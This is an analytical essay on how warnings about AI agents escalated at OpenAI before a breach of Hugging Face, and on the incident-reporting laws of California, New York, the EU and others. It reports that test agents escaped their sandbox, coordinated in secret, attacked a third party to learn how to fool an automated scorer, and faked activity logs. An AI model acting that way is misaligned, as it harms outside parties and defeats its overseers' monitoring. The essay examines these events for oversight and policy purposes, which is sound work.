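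On that day, the on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the test. They could have let it continue and still reported that the barrier was broken, but as far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody was responsible for deciding whether to report it. If grading had been compulsory, someone would have had to write down what the agents could do next, even if everyone agreed that the test should go on.

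The clearest failure under the grading system came between 5 and 7 July. Auditors accept that a company has repaired a material weakness only after the new control has run long enough for someone to test it. OpenAI restarted the tests within two days of finding the compromise, and the agents were on the internet again about a day later. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found new flaws in the service connected to it. A longer wait might not have uncovered those flaws, but the leaders would have had a much better reason to look for them if they had known that the agents were sharing what they learned.

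OpenAI closed the security hole the agents had used but did not address their habit of looking for such holes. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. That may also help explain why JFrog heard about the software flaw within a day or so. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but they had none for reporting what the agents were doing.

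It is less certain that telling the directors would have prevented the breach. They might have accepted an assurance that the matter was under control, as Boeing's directors allegedly did after the first crash. If the Times is right, two employees had already taken a related warning to top executives without success. However, those executives had a release date to meet. A significant deficiency is also reported to directors, who could easily have asked whether anyone else in the company had seen the same thing. On 27 June, the answer would have been yes.

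### What hindsight adds

OpenAI's investigators uncovered several of the most alarming facts later, when they searched millions of model runs and knew what to look for. They found that an agent had first written a file to the service on 20 April, and that on 26 May agents had used other people's exposed credentials to set up a project on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this project was connected to the July breach. It would be unfair to blame a responder in June for missing facts that took weeks to uncover.

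Without those facts, three signals remain: the team's observation in May, the alert in June and the compromise in July. Different people knew about each of these before the breach. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a post the same day. "Should have" is justified for 5 July, but it is harder to be sure about 27 June without knowing what the on-call staff thought at the time.

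Hindsight can also make a warning look rarer than it was. If agents got past some barrier every day, OpenAI's safety committee could not have read a report about each one. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In each, an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or faking results. That averages 11 per company, which a committee could easily read about. The true number is probably much higher, though many of the undocumented cases may be minor.

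### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI is adding rules to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan that will define which unintended model behaviours staff must escalate and how urgently. Its three examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls. Agents had done the first two by the middle of May. If these rules had been in place, the team that saw the message board would not have had to decide whether it was important enough to mention.

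The rules will also name the teams that must take part in a response and specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart might have mattered most in July, when OpenAI resumed the tests without giving a say to everyone who knew about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's outline of the new rules still includes no trigger for telling the board.

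OpenAI's most concrete change is to its alerts. Automated monitors now check models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

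The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that something real was happening, but the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert counted as severe. The rule will sometimes waste computing time, and responders who get too many false alarms may start dismissing alerts too quickly. To judge how well the rule works, an outsider would need to know how many severe alerts there have been and how many led to a pause.

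OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a generous test, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI's staff actually had much more warning, with two weeks from the June alert and more than six weeks from the first sighting in May. Better monitors are very useful against agents that work quickly, but they don't replace a person who remembers what another team saw weeks earlier.

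The outside evidence so far is mixed. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several, so OpenAI may be no worse than its rivals. Letting outsiders attack the system is a good sign, and the company can fix weaknesses it knows about. But a lack of alerts from the monitor is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

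OpenAI has also reviewed past activity. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have affected them, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It started with cases in which models might have bypassed someone's security controls or disrupted an online service. On 25 September it added that agents had sent some training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of these events were less serious than the Hugging Face breach, but together they showed a pattern that no single event did. The review was still going on.

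New rules work only if employees are willing to use them. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on a dispute over the firing of people who had been involved in investigating the incident. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with a memo to staff and a public statement. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, an employee who is unsure whether to report something awkward may now hesitate, and the company won't know how many reports it has missed.

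### METR's call for independent investigations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, companies would systematically record incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the cause of the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedies would deal with it.

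For a full investigation, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to get the basic facts out sooner.

METR and Redwood Research got some of this access for their own investigation, which OpenAI had requested. They read about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning, but could not run the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had cut off access to it. According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), they counted about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages and found that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

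METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into missing their cheating. Many reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers. A director would want to know this, since an agent that tries to hide its cheating is more worrying than one that only cheats.

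OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period began on the day the tests resumed, after OpenAI's staff had made their decisions about the May observation, the June alert and the July compromise, so METR and Redwood could not investigate how the warnings had failed to move up the company. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than its findings. OpenAI's own report covers the earlier weeks, but *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that it contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

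The public still doesn't know why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June. The staff may have seen many similar alerts, misunderstood this one, or felt that stopping an important test was not their decision. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. METR's questions are mostly about the models, which suits its expertise, but investigators with the right to interview staff could easily ask about these decisions too.

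The proposal also leaves open which incidents count as the worst. If companies choose them by the harm done, they will leave out most near misses. By that test, the compromise at OpenAI would probably not have qualified on 5 July, because as far as the company's security team knew, it had hurt nobody outside the company. It would have qualified if OpenAI had judged it by what could have happened, as an auditor would.

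Each company can add up only the incidents it knows about. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR had published its 44 cases in May, so by the June alert, anyone at OpenAI could have read that agents at several companies were escaping from their test environments.

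## When a government must be told

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a day after its staff made the connection. The announcement was voluntary, and it is debatable whether any American law required the company to tell a government. Laws on reporting AI incidents are very new, and lawmakers had to decide what should trigger a report.

A law can require a company to report harm that has happened, such as injuries or damage. It can also require reports of events that could lead to harm, such as a model escaping from a test environment, even if the escape hurt nobody. Or it can require the company to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one, before anything has gone wrong.

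Suppose Calder's model could guide a novice through making a virus. A law about capabilities would require Calder to report when its safety committee declared that the model had reached the biology threshold. A law about events would require a report when a user got past the filters and obtained the instructions. A law about harm would require one only after people had fallen ill. By then the government might well know more than Calder, because the laboratory and the hospital are outside the company. But earlier reports are more likely to be false alarms, since most dangerous capabilities never lead to an incident and most incidents hurt nobody.

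### What California counts as an incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
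- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something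 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. (A July 2025 version of the bill put the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly.)

Every category except deception requires harm, and the amount required varies oddly. One broken arm is enough if a developer has lost control of a model. But suppose a terrorist with an ordinary account uses a model to make a weapon that kills 30 people and seriously injures ten. With a total of 40, on the natural reading of the law, the developer would not have to report its model's part in the attack. Nor would it have to report that a foreign government had stolen its most powerful model, unless the theft led to an injury.

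A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If Calder learned that a user was about to release a virus, the risk would be imminent, but the law might not treat the discovery as an incident because the virus would not yet have hurt anyone.

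The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but this law sets no penalty if they fail to.

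### How California hears about capabilities

SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state as soon as a model reaches a capability threshold, but the state can find out later through the summaries the law requires. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries for Cal OES are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

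If Calder declared its biology threshold reached and released the model five weeks later, anyone could read about it on the day of the release. But if Calder kept the model for its own staff for a year, Cal OES would depend on the internal-use summaries, which have to cover only the assessments Calder has made. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points this out in recommendations it published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The law also lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but doesn't authorise it to pass on the summaries.

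Developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not define "materially". If courts apply the term's financial meaning, Calder could violate this rule by publishing an early, low virology score and leaving out a later, high one, even though it had no duty to report the high score as an incident.

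The law has one rule about directors, which concerns reports from employees. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The company must send the employee monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. For the gravest concerns, this is stricter than OpenAI's own policy, under which the company promises only to pass safety concerns to its board committee "as appropriate". But the rule depends on an employee being worried enough to file a report, so a finding that everyone at the company considers under control may still not reach the board.

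### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

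New York will require reports sooner. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the deadline as 72 hours, and when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to make that determination could then be on time in New York but late in California, where the 15 days run from discovery. Neither deadline applies to a model reaching a capability threshold, or to an event outside the shared definition.

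### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

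Lawmakers wrote that definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI explains that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, so an attack that only steals data may not count. The European Commission (2025) did not settle the matter in its draft guidance, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems but not the duty for general-purpose models.

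The Commission's separate guidelines for general-purpose models go further and count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, does the same. Under the code, a company must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm. It must report even if it only suspects that its model was the cause, as long as that is reasonably likely.

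Neither document is itself binding. OpenAI signed the code, while Meta publicly declined to in July 2025. But the Commission enforces the act and has said how it reads the definition, so a company that ignored a serious breach would be taking a risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to three per cent of their worldwide turnover, which for a large company is far more than California's $1 million.

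The EU also has a crude rule about capabilities. The act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Calder would send the same notice whether its model scored 20 or 61 per cent on virology questions. The code asks for more detail in a Model Report, which a company sends to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a new test result, has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable.

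| Rule | What sets off a report | Kind of trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: stolen weights or loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Harm | 15 days from discovery |
| California: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Harm | 15 days from discovery |
| California: deception by a model | The model subverts its developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Event | 15 days from discovery |
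| California: risk from internal use | The company has made an assessment | Capability, indirectly | Every three months, or the company's own schedule |
| California: published report | Release of a new frontier model | Capability, indirectly | On or before release |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | Mostly harm | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or other serious harm | Harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
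| EU guidelines and code: serious cybersecurity breach | The breach itself | Event | 5 days under the code |
| EU AI Act: notification | Training above 10^25 operations | Capability, by proxy | Two weeks |
| EU code: Model Report | Release, or a material change in the risk | Capability | By release, then as needed |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It is uncertain whether it had to, because these duties attach once a company has put a model on the EU market, and an internal research model caused most of the damage. LawAI argues that the whole incident probably fell within the act because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. If every model involved had been internal, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the breach.

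OpenAI has also reported the German wiki incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI did not report a third case from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it. Fear of the consequences should be a weaker reason, since the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

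### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to make AI companies report every cyber incident.

California's law can require a company to report deception by a model even if it harms nobody. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a simpler explanation that doesn't quite match the statute. It reported that companies must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes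 the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the question is whether it meets every part of the deception category. Arnold and Llerena went through these parts in July and thought the evaluation exclusion arguably did not apply, for the reason just given. They were less sure about deception, because the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did.

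More evidence emerged in late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave Cal OES's view. METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach, which did limited financial harm, was far from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But an autonomous cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists under catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a real company. Someone who had thought such an attack unlikely would have good reason to reconsider. A lawyer could defend either view, so Cal OES was probably too quick to treat the matter as clear.

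SB 53 covers incidents involving a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published enough about its internal model to show that it meets this definition. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold.

Even a company that wants to obey must answer most of these questions before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is meant to help a government find out how worrying an event was. The 15-day deadline makes this worse. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the evidence of faked logs came out. The law does not specify whether the 15 days start when a company discovers the event or when it discovers that the event qualifies.

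Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models during training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company proposed covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

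This would make the Hugging Face breach reportable without any argument about deception. But it probably would not have led to a report before the breach, because as far as anyone knew, neither the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May nor the takeover of an internal service in July threatened another company's secrets.

LawAI proposes a broader definition. Companies would have to report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any case of a model circumventing its developer's controls, any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not harm resulted. They would also report near misses and other incidents they considered important to public safety. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

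Under that definition, what the team saw around 26 May would have had to be reported by about 10 June, a month before the breach. It is hard to know what Cal OES would have done with a short, plain statement about agents leaving each other notes. The law does not let it order an investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI therefore wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness. Such a warning could have been the most useful result, since Anthropic and Meta were having similar trouble.

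LawAI also proposes that large developers report to the state every quarter on each kind of catastrophic risk, including any determination that a model has reached a dangerous capability or is likely to reach one. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, they would have to update Cal OES within 24 hours.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November and are summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development,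 and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

Newsom has signed two related bills, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI models and one creating a register of AI auditors. Neither changes what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would still have to amend SB 53.

### Ten incidents on paper

The trouble with the Hugging Face breach may have been bad luck in one unusual case. Before the breach, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) had looked for more general faults. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they designed their own procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tested it on ten real incidents, changing some of the facts to see when the answer changed.

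The procedure has eight criteria. An assessor asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the law excludes the field, as it may for military uses. The assessor escalates immediately if AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if a model's weights were stolen or if control of an AI was lost, even if no harm resulted. Otherwise, the assessor asks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere. The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

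| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
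| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not tell the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

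The procedure excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It excluded the shooting at Tumbler Ridge because AI did not cause it, although a chatbot company had evidence that might have helped the police. These exclusions are defensible for a system about AI-caused harm, but they show that a company might need to tell a government about more than "AI incidents".

Gomez and colleagues attribute the failures they see in existing laws to four design flaws. One is that the laws require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can't see the harm. A company may know that its model gave someone instructions for a weapon, but not what the person did next. Without proof of harm, the company doesn't have to report this, so authorities who later find the harm will never have seen the warning sign.

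Laws also treat each incident separately. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Any one image might seem a moderate harm, but together they did severe harm. SB 53 applies its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up.

Some legal tests are also impractical. To decide whether an incident breached EU protections for fundamental rights, a developer would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. SB 53 sets specific thresholds, but they are so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall well short of them.

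The remaining fault concerns harms with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single day or conversation is the incident. If the whole situation counts as an incident, the duty to report never ends, but if it doesn't count, the government is never told. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes in the rate instead.

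The people who designed the procedure also chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Their account is hard to follow in places. The Grok and ChatGPT cases escalated because the combined harm was severe, yet neither reached the "severe" level in any single category when they applied the scale's numbers. All ten incidents were also notable enough to make the news or a database. Even a procedure that escalated everything would have looked excellent on the serious cases, so the exercise can't show how many trivial incidents this one would escalate.

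They also quote SB 53's section on whistleblowers, where theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property. In the section on reports to Cal OES, the theft must cause death or bodily injury. The duty to report is therefore even narrower than they describe, which strengthens their first criticism. The Hugging Face breach, which came after their April 2026 review of the law, also fits their diagnosis well. Under their procedure, the breach would have been escalated immediately as a loss of control, without anyone having to decide whether the agents had been deceptive.

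### A clock that starts with a decision

The SEC faced the same choice of trigger when it wrote a rule about cyberattacks on listed companies. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which it adopted in July 2023, a company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than within four days of discovering it. "Material" has the same meaning as in the TSC case.

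This gives the company time to find out what happened. On the first day of an attack, managers may not know whether the intruder read one mailbox or copied the whole customer database, and a hasty public filing could mislead investors. But a company could postpone the deadline by postponing the decision, so the SEC required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". For example, the SEC said it would be unreasonable for a board committee that has to judge whether an incident is material to deliberately put off its meeting past the normal time.

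Companies soon used the rule in ways the SEC had not intended. Microsoft discovered on 12 January 2024 that Russian state hackers had got into senior executives' email, and filed a report a week later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned of a similar intrusion on 12 December 2023 and filed six weeks later, on 24 January. Both used the form for material incidents but told investors that the intrusion had not materially affected their operations. They were probably being careful, but investors could not tell from the form whether an incident was important. In May 2024 the SEC's head of corporate disclosure, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed.

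The rule also covers a series of related intrusions, so companies have to consider small ones together. In the months before May 2025, security staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, caught support workers looking at customers' data without a good reason, and the company dismissed them. On 11 May, someone emailed Coinbase demanding money in return for not publishing the data. Coinbase concluded that the earlier episodes had been parts of one campaign and told the SEC within days, estimating the cost at $180 million to $400 million. The deadline led to prompt disclosure once Coinbase had connected the episodes, but a deadline can't ensure that companies look for such connections.

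A deadline like this would have done little for the warnings at OpenAI, because it would not have started. On 27 June the on-call staff had an alert and a message board but had not decided that either was important. The EU's code is better suited to such cases, because its deadline starts when a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, and it also covers reasonable suspicions.

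A government can also be told earlier than investors, because a false alarm does less harm. A Form 8-K is public and can move a share price within minutes, so a false alarm can cost shareholders money. Reports to Cal OES are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so reporting an escape that turns out to be harmless wastes only an hour or two of an official's time.

In May 2025, five associations representing banks covered by the SEC's rule asked the agency to repeal it, arguing that criminals use the threat of public disclosure to pressure victims into paying.

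### Measures in Washington

No general US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous-capability findings. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

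The standards matter more for escalation than the auditors' appointment does. A financial auditor who finds a material weakness must tell the audit committee in writing, and the company can't veto the message. If the January standards require AI auditors to report to directors or the government in a similar way, they could fill some of the gaps in the companies' own policies. If auditors report only to the managers who hired them, directors and the government will be no more likely to hear of a problem. Either way, a company could abandon a voluntary commitment.

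Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

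Requiring approval before each release would make a company present its findings at that point, whether or not it considered them important. This would not by itself help with internal models such as the one that led the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators inside the company could see those models too, and the government would rely much less on managers to decide what to report. But the evaluators would need their own test of importance to decide which of several hundred unusual results to send to Washington.

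OpenAI has called for national requirements that include clear rules on reporting incidents. If Congress passed a reporting duty at least as strict as California's, Cal OES could let developers comply with the federal rule instead. But writing a clear rule could take a long time. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

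## A combined rule, tried on invented findings

Lawmakers still disagree about which AI incidents a company should have to report. Health officials and bank supervisors had similar disagreements, and both settled on rules that combine several kinds of trigger.

### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations oblige almost every country to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could spread across borders. A country must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human flu. For other worrying events, officials answer four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

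1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

When officials know too little to answer the questions, their country should still keep WHO informed under amendments that took effect in September 2025. This was previously optional. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which contains the amended text, also lists clusters of severe respiratory illness with an unknown cause among the events that officials must put through the questions. Eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments.

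The system worked fairly well in 2009. On 18 April, the United States notified WHO's regional office that two children in California had caught a new flu virus (Katz, 2009, *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*). Both recovered, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), so a rule that counted deaths or waited for a hundred cases would have missed them. WHO declared an international emergency a week after the notification, and by 26 May the virus had reached 46 countries. Mexico was slower to notify. Its surveillance systems detected an unusual number of flu-like illnesses on 18 March, but it notified the regional office only in April, after days of discussion.

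Four good questions don't help if the officials who could answer them don't pass on what they know. WHO got its first news of COVID-19 from public sources rather than a formal notification. On 31 December 2019 (WHO has also given 30 December as the date of the first alerts), its office in China noticed a press release about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and other staff saw a media report about the same cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021).

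When officials do use the questions, they will probably catch nearly every serious event, but also report many that aren't serious. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) had an investigator apply the questions to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that weren't, so only about a third of the reports would have been about events of international concern. The investigator and the experts agreed least often on whether an event was serious or unusual, the two vaguest questions.

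### How banks report computer failures

Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has required banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the criteria. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of six conditions, which in simplified form are:

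- It affects more than 10 per cent of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or a similar share of transactions.
- It damages the firm's reputation, for example through news coverage or repeated complaints.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or puts a critical service out of action for more than two.
- It has an impact in at least two EU countries.
- It causes a harmful loss, leak or corruption of data.
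- It costs the firm more than €100,000.

A hacker's break-in to a critical system counts as major by itself if it could cause data loss, since the firm may not know for some time what damage was done.

DORA also counts small incidents together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, appear to have the same root cause, and would collectively meet the criteria. All but the smallest firms must check for such groups every month.

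A firm has to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit stops a firm from gaining time by delaying the classification, which is harder to prevent under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one within a month after that.

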